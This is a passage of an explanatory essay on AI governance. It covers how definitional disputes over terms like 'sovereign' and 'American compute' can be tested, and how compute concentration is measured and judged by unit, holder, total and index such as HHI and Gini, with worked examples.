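# Definitions of Compute Concentration and Dangerous Capability Transfer in AI Governance

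## What a definition does in a governance dispute

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, treaties and company policies that try to steer how AI is developed and used. One standing dispute, over compute concentration, is about whether too few companies or states hold the computing power that advanced AI needs. Another, over dangerous capability transfer, is about which ways of passing an AI ability to someone else could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological attack. Governments, companies and international bodies argue over both, often using the same words in different senses. The definition a government writes into a rule determines which chips, models and firms the rule covers.

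Suppose a data centre stands in a Gulf state and belongs to that state's investment fund. A US cloud company runs it, a French laboratory rents all of it, and its chips are of US design. Whose compute it is depends on how we count. If we count by territory or by owner, it is the Gulf state's; by operator, it is American; and by tenant, it is French. People often count by territory. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, placed almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States as of May 2025, based on where the machines were, regardless of who owned or rented them. The choice among these counts is a question of measurement and can wait until the terms are defined.

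### The basic terms

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. People count it in chips, in operations, in operations per second or in electrical power. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. Operations per second describe a machine, while a total of operations describes a job. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly the rate of a leading AI chip from 2022). Suppose also that the chips achieve 40 per cent of that rate in practice and that the job lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is then

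10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A firm with a tenth of the chips could reach the same total compute in a little under three years. A rule based on total compute would treat the two firms alike, unlike a rule based on the number of chips.

The job in this example is training, in which the developer feeds a model a great deal of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer requests. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, though a popular service gives a great many answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training away its safeguards. Some developers therefore keep their weights private and sell access over the internet,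 while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. An export control is a law that requires permission to transfer listed goods, software or knowledge to a foreign country or person. Under US law, that person may be a colleague in the same office.

### Four kinds of definition

A sentence of the form "X means Y" can do at least four jobs. The phrase "high-performance computer", which has a long history in US export law, can illustrate them all.

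A lexicographer reports usage: speakers apply the phrase, roughly, to machines much faster than most machines of their day. The report is false if speakers don't use the phrase that way. An author can instead stipulate that in her article the phrase covers only machines for scientific simulation. Readers may find this stipulation unhelpful, but it can't be false. An engineer gives a procedure for measuring a machine, for example by the number of operations per second it could perform in theory. A legislator attaches a duty to that number, such as requiring a permit to export any machine above a certain threshold.

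Legislators who borrow a term from specialists may wrongly assume that it keeps its specialist meaning. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the legal research organisation the Institute for Law & AI, points out that courts in many jurisdictions read the words of a statute in their ordinary meaning. A law on "frontier AI" may therefore end up covering whatever the public takes the phrase to cover. A legislature can guard against this with a definition that fixes the boundary of the ordinary meaning, widens it, narrows it, or does several of these at once. The Institute also separates definitions by whether people want them for building AI, studying its effects, or regulating it. A definition that suits developers can be a poor one for regulators. A definition chosen for research can also have political effects. The Institute cites work by Murdick and colleagues in which the definition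 of "AI research" affected the metrics analysts use to judge which country is ahead.

A definition that triggers a duty is over-inclusive if it covers cases its makers had no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses cases they meant to cover. The US controls of the 1990s had both problems. The initial threshold for a high-performance computer was 195 million theoretical operations per second. Because chips kept getting faster, a fixed threshold would eventually have become over-inclusive, covering ordinary commercial machines of no special military interest. Officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. Over the same years, on the Institute's account, the controls also became more under-inclusive, doing less and less to stop US adversaries from getting the computing power they needed. Any per-machine limit is under-inclusive in at least one way, because a buyer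 can connect many machines that each fall below it.

The Institute calls the general problem governance misspecification. The legislator cares about one thing (here, what a foreign military can compute) but writes down a proxy for it (the speed of a single machine), and the proxy drifts away from the goal. People can detect the drift only by comparing what the rule covers with its purpose, not by reading the definition more closely. That comparison requires the legislator to have stated the purpose.

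### Banning the disputed word

Some disputes over definitions are only about what words mean. William James gave the standard example in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the animal, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so separating the two meanings settles the dispute.

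The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a method in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression in that sentence. To test for this, the parties stop using the expression and its undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and whose truth is part of what they were arguing about. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and they can continue with the clearer version. Otherwise, it was probably verbal. In Chalmers's examples, people arguing over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree about whether he used the knife, while people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet".

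Suppose two officials disagree about whether the data centre in the Gulf is "American compute", and they try to state their disagreement without that term or similar ones such as "US-controlled". If they agree about the land, the owner, the operator, the tenant and the chips, and about what would happen in a crisis, they differ only over a label. But one may believe that the cloud company would cut off the French laboratory if Washington told it to, while the other believes that the Gulf state would keep the machines running regardless. They can state that disagreement without the contested term, and contracts, statutes and the location of the technical staff are all evidence about it. As a rough test of whether it belongs to the original dispute, Chalmers asks whether agreement on the cut-off, either way, would bring reasonable officials to agree on the label too. He excludes connections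 that depend only on the meaning of the word. For example, if the officials differ only over whether a UN committee has adopted a definition of "American compute", and both would defer to the committee, their disagreement is a factual one about usage.

For disputes of the form "What is X?", his shortcut is to give each side its own term. One official can say "compute-by-territory" and the other "compute-by-operator", and they can then ask whether they disagree about anything involving either.

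Chalmers presents the method as a heuristic, and its limits matter for policy. Its result applies only to a particular pair of parties, since two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence that two others dispute in substance. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly substantive. Agreement can also be verbal, when two parties accept the same sentence because they read it differently, and diplomats sometimes find this useful. Banning a word can also prevent people from stating a real disagreement. If a language's only moral word were "good", speakers who lost it could no longer state a moral disagreement, though they might still have one. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and confined to especially basic concepts. "Compute" and "transfer" are not nearly that basic. "Fair" may be, and a delegate who calls the present distribution of chips unfair could struggle to make the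 same complaint without using some moral word.

Another worry is that the method discards disputes worth having. Chalmers allows that words sometimes matter. For example, a court has to settle what counts as murder, and whether a community counts an act as "torture" changes how people respond to it. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) builds on cases like these to argue that two speakers can mean different things by a word and still disagree, because each, in using it, is pressing the other to use it the same way. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how people ought to use the word in the setting at hand. They therefore reject an inference philosophers had often made, that two people who really disagree when they use a word must mean the same thing by it.

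The word "sovereign" is a good example. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that US messaging at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi promoted exports of American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partner countries to gain "sovereign" capabilities. Suppose a minister in one of those countries, whose parliament has set aside money for "sovereign AI", tells an American official that a system on foreign chips and in a foreign cloud isn't sovereign. The two may agree about every clause of the contract and still have something to argue about, because the definition of "sovereign" determines who gets the money.

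The philosopher Teresa Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two engineers can argue over whether a "one-gigawatt cluster" must draw a gigawatt or only be able to, with no value at stake, and two ministers can mean the same thing by "open-weight model" and still clash over whether to allow such models. So it isn't enough to say that a dispute is "really" about how to use a word. One also has to ask what permit, subsidy or blame comes with the word, and then put that question without using it. In the dispute over "sovereign", the question is whether this parliament's money should pay for rented American machines, and the minister and the official disagree about that too. With this addition, banning the disputed word can handle most of the cases that interest Plunkett and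 Sundell, and disputed terms in AI governance need this form of the test.

### Do definitions hold up global governance?

In *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (Foreign Policy, 2026), Sarosh Nagar and David Eaves argue that disagreement among governments over what AI is is one core reason concrete international action remains elusive, even though most countries call for some engagement. The commitments from the summit in India are voluntary, and enforcement of those from the earlier summit in Seoul has been shaky. Some people use "AI" to mean ChatGPT and similar systems, others a future superintelligence, and others everyday statistical software. Nagar and Eaves borrow a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who liken this to having only the word "vehicle" for every form of transport. They consider disagreement over how fast and how far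 AI will change things arguably more important. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial but modest" economic effect over decades, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a rapid transformation of nearly every sector.

Banning the disputed word separates these two claims. If delegates couldn't say "AI", they would have to say "language models" or "software that screens job applicants", which would clear up much of the confusion over definitions. Acemoglu and Amodei would still disagree as much as before, because their dispute is about the future and can't be settled by defining terms.

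Some evidence suggests that arguments over AI generally follow this pattern. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared the chains of reasoning behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about AI risk to find the premises on which they diverge. On existential risk, 40.1 per cent of the divergences were over causal claims and 25.7 per cent were over forecasts. If divergences had occurred in proportion to the mix of premises, those shares would have been 28.6 and 10.7 per cent. The study concerns arguments about AI risk, though, and the disagreements in a negotiation over chip exports could be distributed differently.

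Defining AI is still difficult, even when no rival power is involved. New York City struggled to define it for its own purposes, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) used the case to show that subtle differences in definition can have major effects on policy. These difficulties make rules clumsy, but it is less clear that they prevent governments from making rules. The US restricts exports of advanced chips based on their measured performance, and it began doing so without global agreement on what AI is.

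The rival explanation is that governments want different things and choose definitions to suit. Nagar and Eaves grant that this plays a role, but it probably deserves more weight than they give it. An exporter of chips and cloud services has an obvious reason to prefer a definition of "sovereign" that customers can meet by buying its products. Brookings notes that the US government endorsed the voluntary Delhi Declaration while opposing formal global structures, and it is not clear that a better definition of AI would have changed its position. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe the two countries moving apart even as the UN's forum on AI advances. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction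 are too serious to ignore. A crisis would change what governments stand to lose without changing how they define their terms.

It would also change what they believe, however, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. A government that expects modest effects over decades has little interest in a burdensome treaty, while one that expects superintelligence within a few years may have a strong interest in one. The Indian Express' June 2026 opinion piece *On AI, the US and China have an outdated arms race mindset* shows how hard it is to tell which cause comes first. It attributes two policies, Chinese limits on foreign travel by leading AI engineers and a US directive to Anthropic to suspend its frontier models for foreign nationals, to the idea that AI is a weapon to contain. But it also argues that the leading laboratories promoted this idea to gain market share and shape regulation,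 in which case an interest came before the idea. A clearer test would be a government whose commercial position changes while the evidence about AI stays the same. If its preferred definition changes too, the change was probably due to its interests.

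## Measuring compute concentration

Published estimates of the United States' share of the world's compute range from about a fifth to three-quarters. The lowest is based on a census of public cloud services in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu), which found AI chips in 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres). Of those regions, 26 are in the United States, according to *So much for data sovereignty*, ITPro's news report on the results. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 54 per cent of worldwide compute capacity from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) gives the highest figure, roughly 75 per cent of AI supercomputing power as of April 2025, with China at around 15 per cent.

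All three figures can be right. In the first, a region with a few hundred AI chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand, while the third is based on the power of the machines. Every concentration figure depends on a choice of unit, kind of holder, total and index, and readers can't compare it with another figure unless they know all four.

### The unit

The simplest measure is the number of chips, but this gives old and new chips equal weight. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, corrects for this by converting chips into H100-equivalents, named after a leading Nvidia chip from 2022. The conversion compares each chip's highest specified speed for 8-bit operations, a low-precision form of arithmetic suited to AI.

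Which firm holds more compute can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose firm A owns 100,000 new chips, each equal to two H100s, and firm B owns 300,000 older chips, each equal to a third of an H100. B has three-quarters of the chips and, if every chip draws the same amount of power, three-quarters of the megawatts. But A has two-thirds of the H100-equivalents, with 200,000 to B's 100,000.

Epoch points out that H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure because a chip's usefulness depends on the job. The conversion ignores that a chip with a high peak speed may spend much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. Megawatts are often easier for outsiders to estimate, because a large data centre needs a grid connection and permits. However, newer chips perform more operations per second for each megawatt, and some of the power goes to cooling.

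Other researchers use financial data because they can't measure the hardware directly. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, uses cloud revenue as a proxy for installed compute. This leaves out the chips that a company buys for its own use, which could matter a great deal for a firm like Meta. Richardson and colleagues use the reported investment in each data centre. They note that this assumes compute rises in proportion to spending, although bulk discounts and local construction wages also affect costs.

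The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has data that don't rely on monetary figures, but they can't show how much compute a country has. The OECD acknowledges this limitation, which arises because cloud providers don't disclose how many chips they have. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta et al., 2025) describes the original method, which counts cloud regions by location. The OECD now counts availability zones, the smallest locations that a cloud customer can select, and assigns each zone to a tier according to the best chip on offer there. A zone that offers a single type of top-tier chip joins the top tier, however few of those chips it has. The top tier includes both the Nvidia A100 from 2020 and the far faster B300, and the published list puts one chip, Google's TPU v3, in two tiers. The data can still help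 a ministry see whether a domestic start-up could rent a training chip without going abroad.

### The holder

At the data centre in the Gulf, each kind of holder has different powers over the machines.

| Kind of holder | Whose compute it is | What that party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Host territory | The Gulf state's | Apply its laws, cut the power or seize the machines |
| Owner | The investment fund's | Sell the machines or replace the operator |
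| Operator | The US cloud company's | Keep records of use or shut a customer out |
| Tenant | The French laboratory's | Decide what to train, and keep the resulting weights |
| Chip designer | The US designer's | Refuse to supply replacements or software updates |

A list that mixes these kinds of holder would count the same machines several times. For example, if a report credited the data centre to both the Gulf state and the United States, the national shares would add up to more than 100 per cent.

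Hawkins and colleagues build a similar distinction into their account of compute sovereignty. They ask how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country the companies that own the data centres come from, and which country the chip vendors come from. Their census covers nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70 per cent of the global market. It finds AI compute in 33 countries, of which 24 have chips suitable for training and nine can only run finished models. Brazil is the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also have a domestically owned provider operating data centres on their territory. Most of the cloud regions depend on Nvidia for chips.

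That list may be short partly because the census covers only large providers. A country whose compute belongs to a local firm can fail the second test because the census omits that firm. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

The Gulf case also exposes a gap in the three questions. The second asks which companies own the data centres, but the paper describes the highest level of sovereignty in terms of the companies that operate them. The owner and operator are often the same in a census of cloud companies, but in the Gulf a state fund owns the data centres and a US firm operates them. A government that wants to know whether Washington could cut off the service needs to know who the operator is. None of the three questions concerns the tenant, so if the French laboratory trained Europe's best model in the Gulf, France would get no credit at any level.

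Richardson and colleagues looked at who operates data centres, using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024 to identify 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects by number and 48 per cent by value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by value. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all projects by number and 5 per cent by value, which is probably an underestimate because information about China is scarce.

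The 48 per cent is best read as a lower bound. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, which made up 36 per cent of the value. The US share could therefore be anywhere from 48 per cent, if US companies operated none of these projects, to 84 per cent, if they operated all of them. Among projects with a known operator, US companies accounted for three-quarters of the value (48 out of 64 per cent). The true US share is probably lower than three-quarters, since a well-known American cloud company is easier to find in the news than a small local one.

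The word "operator" needs a definition too. Richardson and colleagues applied it to any company that ran a data centre or provided cloud services from it. One firm may supply the building, power and cooling while another controls the machines, and only the firm controlling the machines can easily lock a customer out of their account.

Richardson and colleagues count operators because international law allows a state to claim jurisdiction over its own nationals abroad, including companies, as well as over what happens on its territory. The US government could therefore make a claim on the data centre in the Gulf through the cloud company. They distinguish such a claim from control, which also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. An operator count measures how far a government's legal claims could extend, not how much compute it could switch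 off.

Anyone measuring concentration must also decide how far to merge related companies into one holder. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats DeepMind, Google and their parent company Alphabet as one actor, but notes that some users of its data may want to separate them. Merging subsidiaries with their parent companies raises measured concentration, and grouping companies by country raises it much more.

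### The total

A share also depends on what is being counted in the total. Richardson and colleagues left out data centres in the United States, so their 48 per cent is a share of the rest of the world only. If we combine it with Synergy's estimate that the United States has 54 per cent of world capacity, US companies would operate 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, or about 22 per cent of the world total. US jurisdiction could then reach about 76 per cent of the world's compute through either territory or operators. This figure is very rough because it mixes capacity with investment, some of it only planned, and the two estimates cover different periods. Still, counting operators as well as territory probably makes the American share much larger.

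Epoch reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. The total includes only the compute that Epoch can track, which comes from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips, and Epoch says that it doesn't capture all ownership. If the missing chips amounted to a tenth of the tracked ones and the five firms owned none of them, their share would fall from 71 to about 65 per cent. Gaps could also distort the trend. Epoch starts the comparison in 2024 partly because it tracks Google's chips only from 2023, and the figures were unstable with less than a year of earlier data.

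The Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, has different gaps. Bianchini and colleagues used it to compare countries from 1995 to 2024 and found capacity concentrated in a few of them. The ranking has the advantage of a long history and a common test, but it covers only 500 machines, and only those whose owners choose to submit a result. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, which suits scientific simulation, whereas Epoch converts chips by their 8-bit speed, so a machine can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

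Most owners of large commercial AI clusters don't submit them to the ranking, and China has stopped entering its fastest machines. The ranking therefore misses much of the compute that matters most in current disputes. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024), Colossus, a cluster that xAI and Nvidia built, was to have 2.5 times as many AI chips as Frontier, then the top-ranked American supercomputer. Bianchini and colleagues turned to other data for the American share of AI supercomputing, and they note that private AI supercomputers are outpacing those in universities and government.

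Epoch's data include chips in private clusters if Epoch can trace the purchases. They leave out chips from other manufacturers and the older scientific machines that the Top500 covers well. The ownership share also doesn't reflect where the chips are or who rents them, so a laboratory that rents all its compute has a share of zero.

A country could lead the Top500 ranking of supercomputers while its companies own few AI chips, and a company could own a tenth of the world's AI chips without appearing in the ranking. The ranking is the better source on access to scientific computing, but ownership data are better for assessing who could train the next leading AI model, though they would need to be combined with data on rentals.

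### The index

Once the unit, holder and total are fixed, an index turns the list of shares into one number. Let s₁ be the largest holder's percentage share, s₂ the next largest, and so on down to the last of N holders. The share of the largest n holders is

Cₙ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, squares every share before adding:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N².

Squaring gives large holders more weight. A holder with 40 per cent contributes 1,600 points, while four holders with 10 per cent each contribute 400 between them. Some authors write shares as fractions, which gives an index between 0 and 1, and multiplying by 10,000 converts it to the usual scale. The reciprocal is easier to picture:

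number of equal-sized holders = 10,000 / HHI.

An HHI of 2,500 is what four equal holders would produce.

US merger guidelines from 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated above an HHI of 1,800, according to Akimitsu. The 2010 guidelines had put the mark at 2,500. Epoch's 71 per cent is a sum of five shares, and the page that reports it doesn't give the share of each firm, so the HHI depends on how we fill them in. If the five firms had equal shares of 14.2 per cent, they would contribute 5 × 14.2², or about 1,008. If they had 40, 10, 8, 7 and 6 per cent, they would contribute

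1,600 + 100 + 64 + 49 + 36 = 1,849.

The first result is far below the mark and the second is above it.

The owners of the other 29 per cent also add to the HHI, but not enough to change either conclusion. If none of them is larger than the smallest of the five, they could add at most about 404 points in the equal case, for a total of 1,412. In the unequal case, the total would be between 1,849 and 2,018. Under the same assumption, the most unequal split would give one firm nearly all of the 71 per cent and an HHI of about 5,000. The 71 per cent figure is therefore consistent with anything from seven or more owners of similar size to one dominant firm.

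The rise from 63 to 71 per cent doesn't prove that the HHI rose either. In a hypothetical case, the five firms had shares of 35, 10, 8, 6 and 4 per cent in early 2024 and equal shares at the end of 2025. Their combined share would have risen by eight points, but the HHI would have fallen from at least 1,441 to at most 1,412. Anyone with each owner's share could calculate the real index, and Epoch's underlying dataset tracks purchases by major buyers.

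The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the holders on the list. Arrange the shares from smallest to largest, this time as fractions of the total, and call them a₁ to a_N. Then

G = (2/N)(1·a₁ + 2·a₂ + … + N·a_N) − (N + 1)/N.

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all holders have equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many holders has everything. It can move in the opposite direction from the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). If four firms each own a quarter of all compute, the HHI is 2,500 and the Gini coefficient is 0. If 20 small firms then enter with 1 per cent each, and the original four fall to 20 per cent each, the HHI drops to 1,620, below the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. The Gini coefficient rises to about 0.63 because the new firms have much smaller shares than the original four.

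A critic of the big firms could cite the second number, while the firms' lawyers could cite the first. The HHI and its reciprocal are more useful for judging how few parties a government would have to deal with, since a holder with almost no compute barely affects them. The Gini coefficient is suited to complaints about unequal access, but only if the list includes everyone who has a claim, including countries with no compute, which are easy to leave off.

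Bianchini and colleagues use another inequality measure, the mean log deviation, which takes the logarithm of each country's capacity relative to the average. It is undefined for a country with zero capacity, so researchers must leave such countries out or adjust the data. Anyone comparing countries must also decide whether Luxembourg and India should count as one holder each. The Tony Blair Institute instead compared shares with population, and found that Europe and North America had 60 per cent of installed servers and 17 per cent of the world's people.

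### Comparing published results

Akimitsu applied the HHI to many stages of the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models. The main results are as of July 2026.

| Stage | HHI | What the shares count |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | Use of each provider's models through one online service, OpenRouter |
| Cloud | 1,410 | Revenue of cloud companies |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | Shares of three suppliers |
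| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | Share of one supplier, TSMC |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | Output by country |
| Leading-edge lithography | about 10,000 | One manufacturer, ASML |

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, and packaging joins the two into a working chip. Lithography machines print the chip's circuits, and gallium is a metal that chipmakers use.

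Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest near the final user and rises steeply towards the physical inputs. Packaging has an HHI of 8,100 because TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market, and 90² is 8,100. This is a lower bound, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that a source reports only as a group, but the missing 10 per cent could add no more than 100 points. Lithography scores 10,000 because ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced machines. For AI chips, Akimitsu gives only the largest supplier's share, about 86 per cent, which implies an HHI of at least 7,396.

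Part of the pattern comes from whether a score is calculated by company or by country. The cloud score is by company and the gallium score is by country. The three largest cloud companies, all American, have 63 per cent of revenue. If the cloud score were also calculated by country, the United States would contribute at least 63², or 3,969 points, and the cloud would be well above the US mark. Akimitsu's own figures on who develops frontier models show the same effect. The HHI by organisation was around 490 in 2025, while the HHI by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. The contrast between cloud and chipmaking remains, because the scores for memory, packaging and lithography are all by company too.

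Measures of compute concentration also differ in whether they count the chips companies sell in a year or the chips they own. A supplier with 86 per cent of chip sales doesn't hold 86 per cent of the world's compute, because the chips go to its buyers. The supplier's share of sales is useful to a government that wants to restrict new supply, while Epoch's figure for ownership is useful to one that wants to know who can use the chips already installed.

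Data quality varies widely between stages. Akimitsu grades every figure by how directly someone observed it, giving the best grade to primary counts and official statistics, such as the US Geological Survey's figures for gallium. The cloud figure has the lowest grade because it uses revenue as a proxy for installed compute. The usage figure comes from a snapshot of a single service on 20 July 2026 and excludes people who use a chatbot through its own website. Several chipmaking figures come from market research firms whose methods outsiders can't fully check. The source of the 86 per cent figure for AI chips is particularly unclear, because Akimitsu's text cites a 2021 report while a note to the accompanying table credits analyst estimates and describes the figures as being for 2025. These problems don't change the broad finding that chipmaking is more concentrated than cloud, since even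 a large error would leave packaging far above 1,410. Much better data would be needed to claim that one stage had become slightly more concentrated since last year.

Cen and colleagues studied the ties between organisations instead. Starting from 36 providers of AI models, their software searched the web for news articles, press releases and company blogs, and a language model extracted the relationships from each document. The data run from November 2022 to October 2026. They found 740 companies in the compute and hardware part of the network, with a Gini coefficient of 0.881 and an HHI of 0.054, the highest HHI of the parts they examined. They call the network highly concentrated.

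On the usual scale, 0.054 is 540, which is less than a third of the US threshold and about what 18 equal-sized holders would produce. Cen and colleagues call the network highly concentrated because they compare it with perfect equality. If all 740 companies had the same number of ties, the index would be about 0.00135, so the actual figure is 40 times higher. Akimitsu calls an HHI of 1,410 moderate, even though it is higher than the scores for Cen and colleagues' network. Both calculations are correct and use the same formula, but the results are judged against different benchmarks.

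A company's share in the network is its share of recorded relationships, so an order for billions of dollars' worth of chips counts as much as a small trial. Each relationship involves two companies, so a company that took part in every one would still have only a half share. If it had many small partners, the network's HHI would be about 2,500, whereas a monopoly in a market would score 10,000. The 1,800 threshold therefore has no useful meaning for this network. Cen and colleagues warn that their figures don't measure market strength, and they expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

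Their data are better suited to studying connections between companies. For example, they grouped companies that shared many partners into communities, then looked for companies with ties to other communities. Among compute companies, Nvidia had the most such ties, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. These counts could be a starting point for finding companies whose failure would affect many others, but they don't measure how easily a customer could replace a supplier.

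The data depend heavily on what gets into the news. The search was in English from a San Francisco location, and its coverage is most complete around the 36 model providers, so a chip supplier that deals quietly with Chinese firms may hardly appear. The extraction seems fairly reliable. In a check of 50 relationships against their sources, 45 were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were unavailable.

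The trend over time is harder to interpret because the measures disagree. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration across the whole network is rising, because the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth of companies and the reciprocal of the HHI have all trended roughly upwards. But a higher reciprocal means a lower HHI, which indicates less concentration. As in the example of the 20 small entrants, inequality across the whole list can grow when more companies join, even while the largest ones lose share. The number of companies in the network did rise steadily over the period. The data therefore show a wider gap between the best-connected companies and the rest, but also an increase in the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI.

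## When compute concentration counts as a problem

Suppose one American company owned half of the world's AI chips. A start-up that rents from it might complain about the price. A minister in another country might worry that the US government could order the company to cut her country off. A university researcher might be unable to afford any of the chips, and a citizen might object that nobody outside the company could challenge its decisions. All four could cite the same index to argue that compute is too concentrated, but they would need different evidence for their complaints, and a remedy for one might do nothing for the others.

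### Market power

A seller has market power if it can keep prices above the level competition would allow, or shut out rivals. Evidence would include high margins that last for years without attracting new sellers, customers who can't switch when prices rise, and refusals to supply competitors.

This view belongs mainly to competition authorities, although they have looked more at AI models than at chips. Akimitsu notes that the UK authority's 2023 review covered models and treated compute only as a barrier to entry, and that the US Federal Trade Commission has since studied partnerships between cloud companies and model developers. The usual remedies are to block mergers, punish companies that exclude rivals, and make it easier for customers to switch.

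Breaking up a company can raise prices and reduce output if each part remains a monopoly, as the economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950. Suppose a company designs chips and rents them out, has no costs, and can rent 100 − P chips at a price of P. It earns the most by charging 50 and renting out 50 chips. If it is split into a chip seller and a cloud company, and the cloud company pays w for each chip, the cloud company's best price is (100 + w)/2, so it buys (100 − w)/2 chips. The chip seller therefore earns w(100 − w)/2, which is highest when w is 50. The cloud company then charges 75 and rents out only 25 chips. But the combined company could refuse to sell chips to rival clouds, so a regulator would have to weigh that risk against the higher price after a split.

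Akimitsu also reports the economist Carl Shapiro's 2019 objection to inferring market power from concentration. A company's share may be high because it is efficient. If it makes better chips at lower cost, customers will move to it, and its share will rise while prices fall. The market may also be defined wrongly. Suppose every town has one bookshop and a national chain opens a second shop in each. National concentration rises, but every reader now has two shops to choose from. Shapiro concludes that we need to know why concentration rose, and that we can only find out by studying each market separately.

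Defining the market too broadly or too narrowly could distort the figures for compute. Akimitsu's HHI of 1,410 for cloud companies covers all kinds of cloud services, including website hosting. A laboratory that needs 50,000 linked AI chips has far fewer sellers to choose from, so the figure may understate those sellers' power over the laboratory. Nvidia's share of chip sales, by contrast, may overstate its power over Google, which designs its own AI chips.

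Akimitsu replies that some stages of chipmaking have few or no ready substitutes, so the market can't be called too broad. A chipmaker that needs ASML's most advanced lithography machine, for example, can't buy one elsewhere. This answers the complaint about badly drawn markets, but not the one about efficiency. ASML may be the only seller because no one else has managed to build the machine. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that it took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A customer facing a price rise has the same problem whether the seller invented something difficult or bought up its rivals, but a competition authority should treat the two cases differently.

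The "no substitute" condition also needs a time limit and a price. Sastry and colleagues mention that some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without ASML's machines, though much less efficiently. If so, ASML's customers would stop buying the machines above some price.

Even a monopolist may have little effect on the price of the final product. If manufacturers can't change how much of an input they use, then

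percentage rise in the product's cost = input's share of that cost × percentage rise in the input's price.

If gallium makes up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price makes the chip only 0.9 per cent more expensive. But if the supplier stops selling gallium, the manufacturer can't make the chip. Akimitsu concludes that the main threat from such inputs is the loss of supply. This concern is different from market power, and it matters most when a government controls the supplier.

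### National dependence

A country depends on a foreign state for compute if that state can cut off the supply and the country couldn't replace it in time. The evidence includes whether the foreign government has legal authority over the supplier, how long stocks would last, how long a new factory would take to build, and whether the foreign state has restricted exports before. China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. According to Akimitsu, the price of gallium outside China then rose sharply. The United States can therefore deny chips to other countries while depending on China for a metal used in them.

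A country can be dependent even in a market with many competing sellers if all of them answer to the same government. The remedies are stockpiles, suppliers in other countries and domestic production. Akimitsu is fairly optimistic about production of critical minerals, because reserves are less concentrated than refining wherever there are data on both. Gallium, for example, is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, which are common. China produces about 99 per cent of the primary metal because of its processing capacity, not its geology, so other countries could produce it too if they paid to build refineries.

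Akimitsu adds that antitrust law can't reach these stages of the supply chain because they are under foreign or state control. This seems right for Chinese gallium but too strong for ASML, a Dutch company that the European Commission could investigate.

### Unequal access

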